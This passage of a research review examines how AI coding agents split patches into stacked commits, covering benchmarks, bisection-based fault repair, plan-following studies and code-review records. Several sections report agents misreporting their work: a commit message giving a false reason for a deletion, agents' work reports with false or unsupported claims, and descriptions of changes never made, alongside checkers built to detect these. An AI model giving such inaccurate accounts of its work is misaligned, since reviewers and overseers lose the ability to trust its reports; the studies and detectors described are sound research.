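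Hunks can also be too coarse. In AtomicCommitBench, 2.3% of them contained lines from more than one of the developer's commits, and only 356 of the 800 episodes consisted entirely of hunks that each traced cleanly to one commit. An agent that can only move whole hunks can't fully reproduce the developer's commits in the other episodes. The agents ranked in the same order on the 356 clean episodes as on all 800.

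A benchmark can have a language model judge which of two histories is better instead of using a reference answer. *GitGoodBench* (Lindenbauer, Bogomolov and Zharov, 2025) did this for a task in which an agent divides changes to a single file into commits. The judge compared the agent's history with the developer's twice, in opposite orders, and the agent succeeded only if it won both times. GPT-4o, now a very old model, succeeded in 23% of cases. For comparison, an agent exactly as good as the developer would presumably succeed only about half the time, or less if the judge's verdict often changed with the order. *GitGoodBench* also reports that the model made no meaningful progress with an ordinary command line, partly because it struggled with interactive prompts like those that GitHub's skill teaches agents to avoid.

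### Other languages

Both main benchmarks use only Python. In languages such as Java, Go and Rust, a compiler checks the whole program before it runs, so a call to a missing function anywhere usually breaks the build. This makes it harder to split a change so that every version builds, but a successful build rules out more mistakes.

*EvoClaw* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from a related task. To build a benchmark of long-running development, the researchers had agents regroup and reorder real commits from seven projects in five languages, including Java, Go and Rust. They report that applying the reordered commits often broke compilation or stopped the test tool from finding the tests. In one typical failure, the tests referred to parts of the program that didn't exist yet. The agents dealt with many of these problems by adding missing dependencies and moving commits,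 much as RucTangle does, but human experts had to guide them at important points. The test tools eventually found 3,563 of the 4,090 expected tests (87.1%).

Deng and colleagues' study is only a partial check on the Python results, because its agents mostly rearranged commits that developers had already made, and the project histories were far longer than a single patch. But it suggests that broken intermediate versions also occur in other languages, and that repairing them may take some human help in larger projects.

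### Whether reviewers benefit

No person reviewed any of these splits. Jiang and colleagues found that RucTangle's histories helped four of six models repair faults, but finding the cause of a known failure is a different task from reviewing a change that may have nothing wrong with it. Neither benchmark tested planning the split before writing the code.

An experiment comparing reviews of a stack with reviews of the whole patch could include two stacks, one split by RucTangle and one by an experienced developer. If both led to similar results, teams could leave the splitting to agents. If reviewers did well only with the developer's version, someone would have to correct the agent's boundaries before the review.

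## Experiments on repairing faults with a split history

Splitting a change may make a fault easier to repair later, even if it doesn't help reviewers catch it. When a patch of 3,000 lines breaks something, whoever repairs it may have to search all 3,000 lines. If the same patch went in as eight commits, a program can often work out which commit caused the failure. Jiang and colleagues tested whether a split history helps coding agents repair faults, and it did for most of the models they tried. In one of their cases, however, an incorrect explanation attached to a commit misled an agent.

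### Bisection

A *regression* is a fault that breaks something that used to work. Developers can look for the change that caused it by *bisection*. They test a version in the middle of the history, rule out the half that can't contain that change, and repeat. Git's command for this, `git bisect`, takes a good version, where the test passes, and a bad one, where it fails.

Suppose an agent's patch for the shop went in as eight commits, and customers' discounts then disappear at the checkout. The discount test passed before the first commit and fails after the eighth. If the sixth commit caused the fault, the search goes like this:

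| Version tested | Discount test | Commits still under suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 8 |
| After commit 4 | Passes | 5 to 8 |
| After commit 6 | Fails | 5 and 6 |
| After commit 5 | Passes | 6 |

Bisecting eight commits takes three tests, and doubling the number of commits adds only one more. In an example from Git's manual, 675 versions remain and the search takes roughly ten steps. A stack is so short that a computer could test every version, so having several versions to test matters more than the speed of the search. If the agent had delivered the patch as a single commit, bisection would stop at that commit and leave the whole patch to search.

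If the code after commit 5 doesn't load, the discount test fails there too, but for a different reason. A script that treats every failure as bad would identify commit 5 as the source of the fault. A script can instead have Git skip that version, but Git can then only narrow the source to commit 5 or 6. According to Git's documentation, untestable versions tend to be adjacent, because a breakage often lasts until a much later commit repairs it. One bad boundary in a stack can therefore leave several layers as possible sources of the fault.

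Even when every version runs, bisection finds the commit where the failure first appears, and the mistake may be in a different commit. The Linux kernel documentation's *Posting patches* warns against adding new code that stays unused until the last patch in a series, because bisection will then point to that last patch. It also advises making new code active immediately where possible. Stacks built from the bottom up often leave new code unused until a later layer. For the missing permission check in the wish-list stack, bisection would identify the download layer, although the better repair may be in layer 1. Testing new code in the layer that adds it is a partial substitute for making it active immediately.

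### Repairing what other agents broke

Jiang and colleagues collected 453 patches in which agents had broken tests that used to pass. The patches came from 90 Python projects and six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. At least some of the broken tests passed again later in the same agent's work, which suggests that a repair was possible.

The researchers then gave the broken code to other agents, allowing up to 80 steps per attempt. Some agents got no split history, while others got the patch divided into commits by Armchr, Atomizer or RucTangle, the method that checks that the code loads after every commit. With RucTangle's history, the agents also got the name of the commit that bisection had identified. A repair succeeded only if all the broken tests passed and no previously passing test broke.

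Two models made three attempts at each of the 453 patches. Four more made one attempt at each patch in a sample of 150.

| Repairing model | Successful repairs, no history | Successful repairs, RucTangle | Broken tests all fixed, no history | Broken tests all fixed, RucTangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 26.9% | 31.3% | 32.8% | 39.7% |
| Nemotron | 30.8% | 36.0% | 41.2% | 49.4% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 29.3% | 36.0% | 35.3% | 41.3% |
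| Qwen3.7-Flash | 50.0% | 53.3% | 62.7% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61.3% | 61.3% | 72.0% | 79.3% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 50.0% | 48.7% | 70.7% | 79.3% |

The success rate of a single attempt rose for four models, stayed level for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and fell slightly for GPT-6-Luna. Luna went from 75 repairs to 73, which could easily be chance.

The last two columns show that all six models fixed the broken tests more often with the history, by between 6 and 11 percentage points, and that the stronger models gained about as much as the weaker ones. The stronger models lost much of that gain by breaking something else, which is why the history seems at first to help weaker models more. The number of Luna's attempts that fixed all the target tests but damaged other behaviour rose from 31 of 150 without the history to 46 with it. Five of the six models broke passing tests more often with the history.

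One reason may be that all six models also changed the code more often, which gave them more chances to break something. But this doesn't explain much of Luna's increase, because Luna changed the code in 96% of attempts even without the history. Perhaps an agent that knows which commit caused the fault becomes too ready to undo it. Whatever the cause, a team should run the full test suite after such a repair, not only the tests that were failing.

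Most of the six models are small or cheap, and Luna ran with its reasoning turned off. The strongest current agents may need less help finding a fault, or may do less damage when repairing it.

### Where the gain came from

The agents given RucTangle's history also received the bisection result, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Two other splitting methods, Armchr and Atomizer, supplied a history without bisection and raised success by only 0.5 to 1.9 points for the two main models, compared with 4.4 and 5.2 for RucTangle. This suggests that naming the commit that introduced the fault matters a good deal. But RucTangle's history also differed from theirs in that it had more commits and every version loaded.

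Jiang and colleagues say only that the agents without a history received no split commits. If those agents couldn't see the patch at all, some of the gain may come from learning what had changed, which an unsplit diff would also have shown. A comparison with agents given the original patch as a single commit would have been useful.

In *HAFixAgent*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) gave repair agents information from ordinary project history, taken from an earlier commit that had changed the faulty lines. When the agents knew which lines were faulty, the best form of this history increased the number of repairs by up to 64.3% for weaker models. For the strongest model, the increase was at most 4.4% and not statistically significant. Most of these gains disappeared when an automatic tool had to guess the faulty lines. Shi and colleagues think that wrong guesses led to unrelated commits, which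 the weaker models then followed. These histories didn't come from split patches, but the results fit the idea that history helps mainly when the relevant part can be identified reliably.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether a coarser history would work as well. They took 150 RucTangle histories of at least four commits and merged neighbouring commits at random until about half remained. They ran bisection again and gave the results to Nemotron, which made three attempts per patch. Its success rate fell from 34.9% to 31.8%, or about 14 fewer successes in 450 attempts. It also broke passing tests in 28.4% of attempts, up from 25.6%.

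This doesn't show that eight commits are better than four, because the merging changed several things at once. It left more code to search in the commit that bisection identified. Random merging also combined edits with different purposes, which a sensible split into four would avoid, and the researchers joined the messages of merged commits end to end. The test still gives a weak reason not to squash, since a team that squashes each layer as it merges loses the boundaries between that layer's commits.

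### One explanation that helped and one that didn't

Jiang and colleagues examined patches where the same model got different results with and without the history. They chose these patches for that difference, so the patches show how a history can affect a repair but not how often it does.

In the first, an agent working on the project pydantic-xml had added a call to `consume()`, which marks part of an XML file as processed so that the program won't report it as unexpected input. The call also empties that part, and the agent had put it too early. In simplified form:

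```python
# The fault
element.consume()         # marks the element as processed and empties it
result = read(element)    # nothing left to read

# The repair
result = read(element)
element.consume()
```

Without the history, Qwen3-Coder-Next removed the call in one attempt. The failing test then passed, but three others failed because the program now reported processed elements as unexpected. With the history, Qwen read the commit message, which explained why the call was there. It kept the call and moved it below the line that reads the contents, and every test passed.

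In the second case, an agent had broken eight tests in the project poethepoet by deleting the code that adds line breaks at the end of the help text. Nemotron failed all three times without the history, but with it restored the line breaks and fixed all eight tests in every attempt.

Qwen received the same history and did worse. It found the deleted code and repeatedly proposed restoring it. But the commit message described the line breaks as "redundant" because "callers already handle line breaks", which was false. Qwen's reasoning kept returning to this message and to the possibility that the tests were wrong, until it ran out of steps without changing anything. In a second attempt, its output included similar doubts, but it eventually restored the code.

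The agent that wrote this message had split the patch but hadn't written the code. It presumably saw a deletion, assumed there was a good reason for it and supplied one. An agent that splits its own work is more likely to know why it made each change, although it can still be wrong. A human reviewer might also accept the deletion because the message explains it neatly. Jiang and colleagues didn't test human review, so how often this would happen is unknown.

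### Checking what agents write about their layers

Each layer in a stack has its own description, so an agent that writes a stack of five has five descriptions to get right. Shorter changes may be easier to describe. Pham and Ghaleb (2026) found in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* that agents' commit messages matched the code somewhat better than people's (0.72 against 0.68 on a similarity scale), while their descriptions of whole pull requests matched the commits slightly less well (0.86 against 0.88). The differences are small, and a message can closely match the code but still give the wrong reason for the change.

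Descriptions that plainly don't match the code seem to be uncommon. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) scored 23,247 agent-written pull requests and found a serious mismatch in 406 of them (1.7%). They also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by hand. The most common problem was describing changes the agent hadn't made (45.4%), and another 22.0% understated the scope of the change.

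Projects accepted 28.3% of the 406 pull requests with serious mismatches and 80.0% of the rest. The mismatched ones that merged took an average of 55.8 hours, compared with 16.0 for the others. Bad descriptions may not explain all of the rejections. More than half of the 406 came from GitHub Copilot, and projects accepted only 3.4% of those. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look out for empty diffs and work-in-progress labels, so some of these pull requests were probably unfinished. The link with rejection remained after they adjusted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, but the study is observational.

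More importantly, their score would probably have missed the "redundant" message. It compares a description's length with the size of the change, the kinds of file it mentions with the files that changed, and its wording with the type of task, but it doesn't check the reasons given. In a sample labelled by people, it caught only 55% of the clear mismatches it was meant to find. The 1.7% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often agents give a false reason for a real change.

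False reasons are also harder for AI checkers to detect. In *CodeFuse-CommitEval*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) altered accurate commit messages in seven ways and asked six models whether each message fitted its diff. With a plain prompt, Kimi-K2 caught 91.5% of the messages that named the wrong component but only 67.4% of those that gave the wrong purpose. Newer models should do better, but part of the difficulty is that the diff may not contain the information needed to check the stated purpose. A checker has to read the callers to find out whether they already handle line breaks, and in a stack the callers may be in another layer.

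It also helps to give the checker a record of what the agent did. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports that agents wrote about their own work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. These reports cover more than a commit message does, including which tests ran and where the code went. In one case from a separate set, an agent said its fix was "already on that PR", although the pull request had merged over an hour before the agent created the fix. An agent could easily make this mistake with a stack, because lower layers can merge while it is still working on upper ones.

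Yang and colleagues then built a checker that compares each claim with the log of the agent's commands and their results. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When the same model was given the same logs but only a one-line request, it caught 60%. A team that wants to check its agents' layer descriptions should therefore keep these logs and tell the checker what kinds of error to look for.

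The agent can make checking easier by separating what it observed from what it believes. An observation such as "Deletes the line breaks at the end of the help text; eight tests now fail" would have led Qwen directly to the repair. "Callers already handle line breaks" is a claim about code outside the diff, and an agent making such a claim should list the callers it checked.

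## Evidence on planning the split before writing the code

An agent that plans the split before writing the code has to predict which parts the feature will need, which parts depend on others, and where the work could stop and still leave a working program, whereas an agent that splits a finished patch can see all the code it has to sort. Researchers have tested some of these planning skills separately, but nobody seems to have measured how much harder it is for an agent to deliver a feature in planned layers than in one patch.

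### Predicting the layers

Suppose the shop wants to let customers share wish lists through private links that expire. The agent plans four layers: a database column for each link's secret code, a page that shows the list, a button that creates the link, and a check that rejects expired links.

Each kind of prediction can fail. The shop may need a way to cancel a link, which nobody thinks of until the page exists. The page may need a function that the plan puts in the layer above it, with the button. And if merging stops after the third layer, customers can create links that never expire.

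GitHub tells developers to "design a stack before you generate code" and says a layer is probably too big if it needs a long description. In GitHub's product-search example, each planned layer depends on the one directly below, and nothing unexpected turns up while the agents write the code. Work on real features is seldom this predictable, which is why Cognition argues that people rarely know what form a change will take until they are well into it.

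The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Cognition also says that the boundaries in a good stack are almost always architectural. For example, a change to an interface comes before the screen that uses it. An agent can often predict that kind of order from the existing code, but it has much less information for predicting parts that nobody has thought of yet.

*Build Wide, Ship Narrow*, a developer's blog post, describes a middle course. The developer first settles the main design decisions, such as what happens if a request to another service fails. They build the whole feature and demonstrate it, and only then split it "along the boundaries the code revealed". This avoids guessing the boundaries, but nobody reviews the bottom layer before the rest of the code depends on it. The split can also still go wrong in the ways seen in the benchmarks.

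### Two kinds of dependency

*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that helps developers run several coding agents at once. The tool checks a list of tasks for two kinds of relationship. In an *output dependency*, one task needs something that another produces. For example, tests of how a program retries a failed import have to wait until someone decides how many retries to allow. In a *shared-file conflict*, two tasks change the same file but neither needs the other's result. The tool recommends doing these one after the other so that the agents don't make overlapping edits.

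Suppose the shop also wants a printable version of the wish-list page. The relationships might look like this:

| Tasks | Relationship | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Column and sharing page | Output dependency: the page looks up codes in the column | Column first |
| Column and button | Output dependency: the button stores codes in the column | Column first |
| Sharing page and printable version | Shared-file conflict: both change `pages.py` | Either first, but not at the same time |
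| Column and printable version | None | Any order, or at the same time |

The printable version doesn't belong in the stack. It can have its own pull request against the trunk, although whoever merges second may have to resolve a conflict in `pages.py`. If the agent mistakes the file conflict for an output dependency, it will put the printable version in the stack, where an objection to one feature can needlessly delay the other.

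The table can also show that two changes are independent, which a stack can't. If the sharing page and the button need the column but not each other, two agents can write them at the same time. A stack still has to put one above the other, so the upper one can't merge until the lower one is ready. Neither kind of dependency identifies a safe place to stop, so a plan could include every relationship in the table correctly and still leave the expiry check until last.

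*SPOQ* (Carbowitz and Kumar, 2026) requires the planner to list each task's prerequisites and the files it will change. A program then groups the tasks into waves, and agents can work on all the tasks in a wave at the same time. The program considers only the prerequisites, so when two tasks change the same file, the planner has to make one a prerequisite of the other to keep two agents from editing that file at once.

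In a test on four features, this structured planning raised the plan's completeness score from 93.0 to 99.75. It also eliminated circular plans, in which tasks wait for one another and so can't be ordered into separate layers. In another experiment, human review reduced the remaining defects from 0.47 to 0.03 per task. These results come from the company that developed the method, and a better score for a plan doesn't necessarily mean better code.

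### Planning with ParallelPilot

Long and colleagues tested their tool, ParallelPilot, on 16 developers at their own company. Each developer spent 20 minutes on each of two small applications, using ParallelPilot for one and only GitHub Copilot for the other. Each application came with six written tasks, including two that changed the same file and two where one depended on the other.

Developers completed an average of 5.69 tasks with the tool and 4.19 without it. They also rated their understanding of the dependencies higher with the tool (5.50 out of 7, compared with 3.44). In both conditions, they spent about a quarter of their working time planning and separating the tasks, which works out to roughly 3.4 minutes with the tool and 4.4 without. Good support may therefore make planning faster and clearer.

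However, the researchers had already divided the work into six tasks. The developers had to order and assign these tasks but didn't have to identify them, and identifying them is the harder part of planning a stack. Half the participants had said beforehand that they found it difficult to break work into tasks. The tool also included activity logs and a dashboard for monitoring the agents, and the experiment can't separate their effects from the planner's.

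Nobody in the study had to review code, manage pull requests or merge anything. The developers didn't feel significantly more in control with the tool, and nine of the 16 saw no difference in how easy the output was to verify. One reported a tendency to "just keep going forward" and inspect the work less deeply when a plan was visible. A plan for a stack could have the same effect on reviewers, who may assume that a layer is right because it arrived in the planned order.

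### Whether agents keep to their plans

A plan helps reviewers only if the agent follows it, or says when it hasn't. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents follow their plans, using three fairly small open models on household, web and coding tasks. The coding tasks were 500 real problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of faults in Python projects. Each model wrote a plan, and an agent running the same model received it as text and chose its actions one at a time. A program then checked whether the agent had carried out every step in the declared order, allowing extra actions between steps.

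On the coding tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed its whole plan 25.4% of the time, Qwen3.6-35B 23.5% and Gemma-4-26B 12.1%. The paper's headline range of 22–45% for three of its benchmarks leaves out Gemma's coding result. The models followed 13–26% of coding plans with four or five steps in full, but only 4–16% of those with six or seven.

These figures look worse than they are because a single missed step fails the whole plan. If DeepSeek had the same independent chance of carrying out each step, its result would correspond to completing about 74% of them. The check is also unreliable. On a sample of household tasks, its agreement with two human judges was 0.31 and 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges agreed with each other only slightly more (0.35), so people also find it hard to tell whether an agent followed its plan.

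Oota and colleagues also built programs that made the agent follow the plan's structure. The next table shows the share of coding tasks each method solved.

| Method | DeepSeek | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 38.4% | 17.9% | 12.7% |
| Plan supplied as text | 36.0% | 22.3% | 12.6% |
| Fixed plan, enforced | 37.2% | 30.3% | 24.7% |
| One step at a time, revising the plan | 39.5% | 23.9% | 17.0% |
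| Subgoals delegated to separate workers | 44.2% | 33.0% | 29.0% |

Giving the agent a plan made little difference on its own for two of the three models. Delegating subgoals worked best for all three, which is encouraging for GitHub's arrangement of assigning layers to specialised agents. For Qwen and Gemma, a fixed plan worked better than one the agent kept revising. But it is usually clear much earlier what a bug fix will involve than what a whole feature will, so revising the plan may be more valuable in a stack.

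The steps in these plans were parts of a single fix, not layers, and stronger models would probably follow their plans more faithfully. Even so, a team shouldn't assume that an agent given a five-layer plan will produce five matching layers. Asking for one layer at a time, as GitHub's tutorial does, is closer to enforcing the plan. A program could also compare the files each layer changes with those listed in the plan, and prompt the agent to explain any difference. Reviewers should be wary of accepting a gap in one layer because the plan fills it in a later layer that doesn't exist yet.

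Approving the plan beforehand may not be much protection either, because a sensible-looking plan is weak evidence that the work will turn out well. On the household tasks, a model's rating of a plan's quality correlated at most 0.18 with whether the agent succeeded. Carbowitz and Kumar's result suggests that a person who knows the project might judge a coding plan better than that.

### Changing direction partway through

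Benchmarks of splitting have avoided this problem by starting with finished code. Lin and colleagues say they didn't test commits made during the work because an agent may misunderstand the request and backtrack after a correction. An untidy commit history could then reflect an unclear request rather than a poor ability to organise changes.

For example, an agent might first give each customer one sharing link. If the developer then explains that every wish list needs its own, the agent has to move the link column to a different table. An agent writing one patch can correct this before anyone reviews the code, but one that has already delivered the column as layer 1 and built the page and button on top has to change layer 1, rebase the other layers and ask for another review.

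Lin and colleagues were right to exclude such cases from a test of how well agents organise a finished change. But a test of planning the split before writing the code has to include them, because a wrong plan does the most harm in these cases.

### Measuring the cost of planned layers

*WideSWE* (2026) provides the closest comparison of task success. It tests agents on changes that span several code repositories, and counts a task as solved only if every targeted repository passes its tests. Agents solved 43.33% of new-feature tasks when they worked on the repositories jointly and 31.67% when they worked on each independently. For bug fixes, working independently did better, with 44.83% solved compared with 34.48% for joint work.

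These percentages could have come from as few as 60 features and 29 bug fixes, and the gaps would then be seven features and three bug fixes. The result for features is a reason to worry about dividing connected work, but an agent building a stack can see the layers below, so it isn't working independently in the same sense.

In *daVinci-Agency* (2026), researchers trained the model GLM-4.6 on 239 examples of work carried out across chains of up to five linked pull requests. The model's success rate on SWE-bench rose from 60.8% to 63.2%, and it used an average of 113,600 fewer tokens per task. This suggests that practice at building on earlier changes can make an agent more efficient. But the researchers supplied the stages and an overview of the whole chain, so the agent never had to plan them. The SWE-bench tasks also didn't require it to deliver its work in layers.

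A direct experiment would give the same agent the same features, each large enough to need a stack, and compare four ways of working:

| Method | Before coding | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Plain patch | No required plan | One patch |
| Planned patch | A plan in layers | One patch |
| Planned stack | A plan in layers | One tested layer at a time |
| Split patch | No required plan | One patch, which the agent then divides |

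Comparing the planned patch with the plain one would show whether planning itself helps. Comparing the planned stack with the planned patch would show the downside of delivering the work in steps. Without the planned patch, researchers could credit small layers with a benefit that came from planning. Teams choosing between planning first and splitting afterwards would care most about how the planned stack compares with the split patch.

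The researchers would judge the finished feature with hidden tests and record tokens, elapsed time and how often the agent moved code between layers. They should include failed attempts in the totals. Suppose a plain patch takes a million tokens per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time, while a planned stack takes 1.3 million and succeeds 70% of the time. The patch then averages about 1.67 million tokens per success and the stack about 1.86 million, so the stack uses about 11% more tokens per success even though it fails less often.

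Such an experiment would need about 350 independent attempts with each method to tell a 60% success rate from a 70% one with reasonable confidence, and nearly 1,500 to tell 60% from 65%. Agents can make that many attempts, but for some features a person should also approve the plan and correct misunderstandings. The researchers would need to record that person's time separately from the agent's, because a stack that takes a person fifteen minutes to plan and saves ten minutes of review doesn't reduce the total human time.

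## Review records of stacked changes and of agent pull requests

Review tools record when a developer uploads a change, how often they revise it, who comments and when it merges. Researchers have used these records to study real code reviewed under real deadlines, and to cover far more reviews than an experiment could include. But developers choose which changes to stack, so stacked changes may differ from others in ways unrelated to stacking. The largest study of stacks covers projects that use Gerrit. Studies of agents' work mostly examine individual pull requests, and companies' records often mix agents' code with code written by people.

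### How Gerrit projects use stacks

Belhouchette and colleagues collected 401,256 changes from 15 projects in three open-source communities: OpenStack, Wikimedia (the organisation behind Wikipedia) and ONAP, which makes software for running telephone and data networks. They found 29,580 relation chains, Gerrit's name for stacks.

Most chains are short. The median length is two changes in 12 of the 15 projects, and in 11 projects at least three quarters of chains have four changes or fewer, so Devin's five-layer example would be unusually long in most projects. Some chains are very long, including one of 98 changes in an ONAP project. The researchers' overall figures exclude an automatically generated chain of 59,945 changes in Wikimedia's server configuration.

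Apart from that configuration project, between 5.1% and 48.5% of each project's changes belong to a chain, with a median of 17%. According to the paper's abstract, chains became more common in 14 of the 15 projects, but the project-by-project results show a rise in ten, a fall in four and no clear trend in one. All four that fell belong to ONAP. In one of them, chains made up more than 60% of changes in some months of 2018 and 2019 but less than 20% by 2024. The records contain no explanation for these declines.

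Many of the longest chains came from large clean-ups. In December 2018, one OpenStack developer created 17 chains, the longest with 22 changes, to deal with warnings from a Python code checker. The fix for one kind of warning may not need the fix for another, but Gerrit links a change to its parent whether or not the code requires that order. Some of these chains may therefore contain changes that could have gone in separately, and the study can't distinguish them from stacks like the wish-list example, where each layer needs the one below.

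### Time under review

Belhouchette and colleagues report that chained changes stayed open a median of 2.6 times as long as single changes of similar size, and went through 1.5 times as many revisions. They measured the time from the first upload until the change was merged or abandoned.

The difference is clearest in OpenStack, where chained changes of 30 to 99 lines spent a median of 324 hours under review, compared with 180 hours for single changes. But the two groups overlap a great deal. A randomly chosen chained change would have taken longer than a randomly chosen single change only about 59% of the time.

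In ONAP, changes of up to 99 lines took about the same time whether or not they were in a chain. In Wikimedia, the result depended on size:

| Lines changed | Median hours under review, in a chain | Median hours under review, single |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 9 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 10 to 29 | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| 30 to 99 | 19.8 | 11.2 |
| 100 to 999 | 66.4 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 or more | 59.2 | 0.4 |

The smallest chained changes got through review faster than single ones, and the largest took about 150 times as long. Neither extreme is strong evidence about stacking. Half of the single changes of 1,000 lines or more left review within about 23 minutes, and more than half were never revised. Participants in Baum and colleagues' experiment spent three seconds a line on their largest change, and at that pace 1,000 lines take 50 minutes to read. Many of these single changes were presumably routine updates that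 nobody read in full. The very fast small changes in chains may also be machine-made, because Belhouchette and colleagues don't make clear whether this comparison leaves out the server configuration project.

### Why stacking may not cause the delay

The simplest alternative explanation is that developers stack difficult work. A 50-line change to how a program stores its data may need a week of discussion, while one to its documentation may need none. If developers chain the first and submit the second alone, chained changes will look slow even if stacking has no effect. Belhouchette and colleagues compared changes of similar size, but they acknowledge that they couldn't account for how complex the task was.

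Slow reviews can also create chains, because the longer a change stays open, the more time people have to build on it. This can't be the whole explanation, though. In OpenStack, the top layers of chains, which have nothing built on them, took a median of 324 hours, longer than the 270 hours for bottom layers.

Part of the delay for upper layers comes from the merge order. Even if a reviewer approves the top layer on the first day, that layer can't merge until every layer below it has. This doesn't mean that the whole feature arrives later than it would have as a single change.

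Suppose a team splits a 300-line feature into three layers of 100 lines, which merge after three, four and five days. An unrelated 100-line change usually takes the same team two days. All three layers are slow by the Gerrit study's measure. But if the unsplit feature would have taken seven days, stacking delivered it two days sooner. A team deciding whether to stack needs to compare the whole stack with the unsplit patch, but the Gerrit records contain no unsplit version of the same work.

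The researchers decided whether a change belonged to a chain from its last revision, which blurs the groups somewhat. A change that spent weeks on top of another and then moved to the trunk could count as single if nothing else depended on it.

Stacking can still cause delays. Rebasing takes effort, and reviewers do wait for lower layers. On a chain of 17 changes in ONAP, one reviewer withheld approval with the comment "waiting for parent to be verified". But the figure of 2.6 shouldn't be used to calculate what a team would lose by stacking.

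### Middle layers and reviewers' comments

Middle layers spent the longest under review in all three communities, with a median of 362 hours in OpenStack. Belhouchette and colleagues report the same median number of revisions for middle and bottom layers, three in OpenStack and Wikimedia and two in ONAP, even though they describe middle layers as the most revised. The longer time therefore seems to come more from waiting than from extra rounds of correction, although medians may not reflect differences among the most heavily revised changes.

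When the bottom layer of a chain had a long review, the layers above usually did too (a typical correlation of 0.61), probably because difficult projects need more attention throughout. The paper recommends focusing review on the bottom layer, claiming that this goes with less work on each layer above, which is the opposite of what the correlation shows. Reviewing the bottom layer early may still be sensible, but these records don't show that it saves work later.

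The paper's figures also contradict its claim that, in every size group, OpenStack reviewers left more comments on specific lines of chained changes than of single ones. For changes of 30 to 99 lines, the median was four comments on chained changes and 15 on single ones. Two of the paper's tables seem to swap the labels for line comments and general discussion, so it is hard to be sure which numbers are which. Whichever labels are correct, chained changes received fewer comments in at least four of the five size groups.

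Fewer comments per layer could mean that reviewers looked less closely, or that they raised a point once, on one layer, when it applied to the whole stack. Finding out which would require reading the comments and checking which faults reached the finished code. The study measured review activity, not faults, so it doesn't show whether stacked code was any better.

### Testing and reordering

Stacking multiplies the number of versions CI has to test. If an agent uploads five layers and then fixes the lowest, CI tests ten versions, compared with two for a single patch that is corrected once.

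The Gerrit records support the claim that stacks increase the load on CI, but probably exaggerate the increase. In OpenStack, which has strict rules about testing before a merge, the median chained change had 10 to 14 CI jobs, depending on its position in the chain, while the median single change had none. Belhouchette and colleagues describe this as a five- to twenty-fold increase. But OpenStack presumably tests single changes too, so a median of zero suggests that the count missed some jobs. The researchers counted messages from a list of known automatic accounts, which would leave out jobs reported by any account not on the list.

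The averages look more believable. Among OpenStack changes of 100 to 999 lines, chained changes averaged 30.3 jobs, about two and a half times the 12.3 for single changes. In ONAP, where the rules are looser, there was little sign of an increase.

Testing may also explain why stacks merge slowly in some projects. The median gap between one layer's merge and the next was two to ten hours in every OpenStack project, and less than an hour in the Wikimedia and ONAP projects. Belhouchette and colleagues attribute this to OpenStack's testing rules, which is plausible, although the three communities differ in many other ways. The median gap between uploads was only 14 minutes, which suggests that authors often had the next layer ready or nearly ready. Using an agent to write layers faster would do little to shorten the wait for tests and approvals.

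Some stacks took far longer to land. The longest gap between two consecutive merges in one chain was 2.85 years, during which the intermediate version stayed in use.

Stacks also changed during review. In 33.5% of chained changes, the final version had a different parent from the first, not counting trivial rebases. Most often, a change was detached from a parent that was still under review, perhaps because the author realised that the change didn't need it. Sometimes the parent had been abandoned, as in one ONAP review where the author had to move the upper change to the main branch.

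Even people who know their project well often revise the order of their changes after review begins. This doesn't mean that a third of the original splits were bad. An agent working from a fixed plan of five layers would also need to be able to change the order and tell the reviewers what had moved.

### What agents send for review

Agents' pull requests often combine several kinds of work. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, compared 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code between February and April 2025 to 567 that the same developers made without a coding agent. Both sets came from the same 157 open-source projects, but some of the human pull requests were from as early as April 2024.

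| | With Claude Code | Without an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 83.8% | 91.0% |
| Several purposes (sample of merged pull requests) | 39.9% | 12.2% |
| Median lines added | 48 | 24 |
| Median files changed | 2 | 2 |
| Median length of description (words) | 355 | 56 |
| Merged without revision (share of those merged) | 54.9% | 58.5% |
| Median time to merge (hours) | 1.23 | 1.04 |

The share of pull requests that mixed unrelated work was probably much smaller than 39.9%. The most common combinations were a new feature with tests (9.0% of the sample), refactoring with tests (7.7%) and a bug fix with tests (7.7%). If these groups don't overlap, they account for about three fifths of the 39.9% that had more than one purpose. A good stack keeps tests with the code they test, so it would leave many of these changes whole.

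Watanabe and colleagues name excessive size among the leading reasons for rejection, but it accounts for only three of the 92 rejected pull requests. The person who closed one of these wanted smaller, more focused pull requests. The most common stated reason, in 11 cases, was that the project had solved the problem another way. Another 59 had no explanation, so size may have mattered more often than was recorded, but there is no evidence here that it was a major cause.

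The long descriptions also add up in a stack. If an agent wrote 355 words about each of five layers, the reviewer would have almost 1,800 words to read before reaching any code. Some of that would be useful context, but repeated background can waste the attention that stacking is meant to save.

The results on size were different in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026), a later comparison of 24,014 merged pull requests by agents and 5,081 by people. The agents' pull requests were generally smaller and touched fewer files, with the clearest differences in the number of files and deleted lines. GitHub Copilot's changes were consistently small, while those from Claude Code and Codex varied more in size.

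They conclude that people's pull requests often involve more commits, but their totals work out to about 18 commits per agent pull request and fewer than five per human one. A few agent pull requests with enormous numbers of commits could explain the discrepancy, or one of the figures could be wrong. Either way, the study doesn't reliably show whether agents divide their work into commits.

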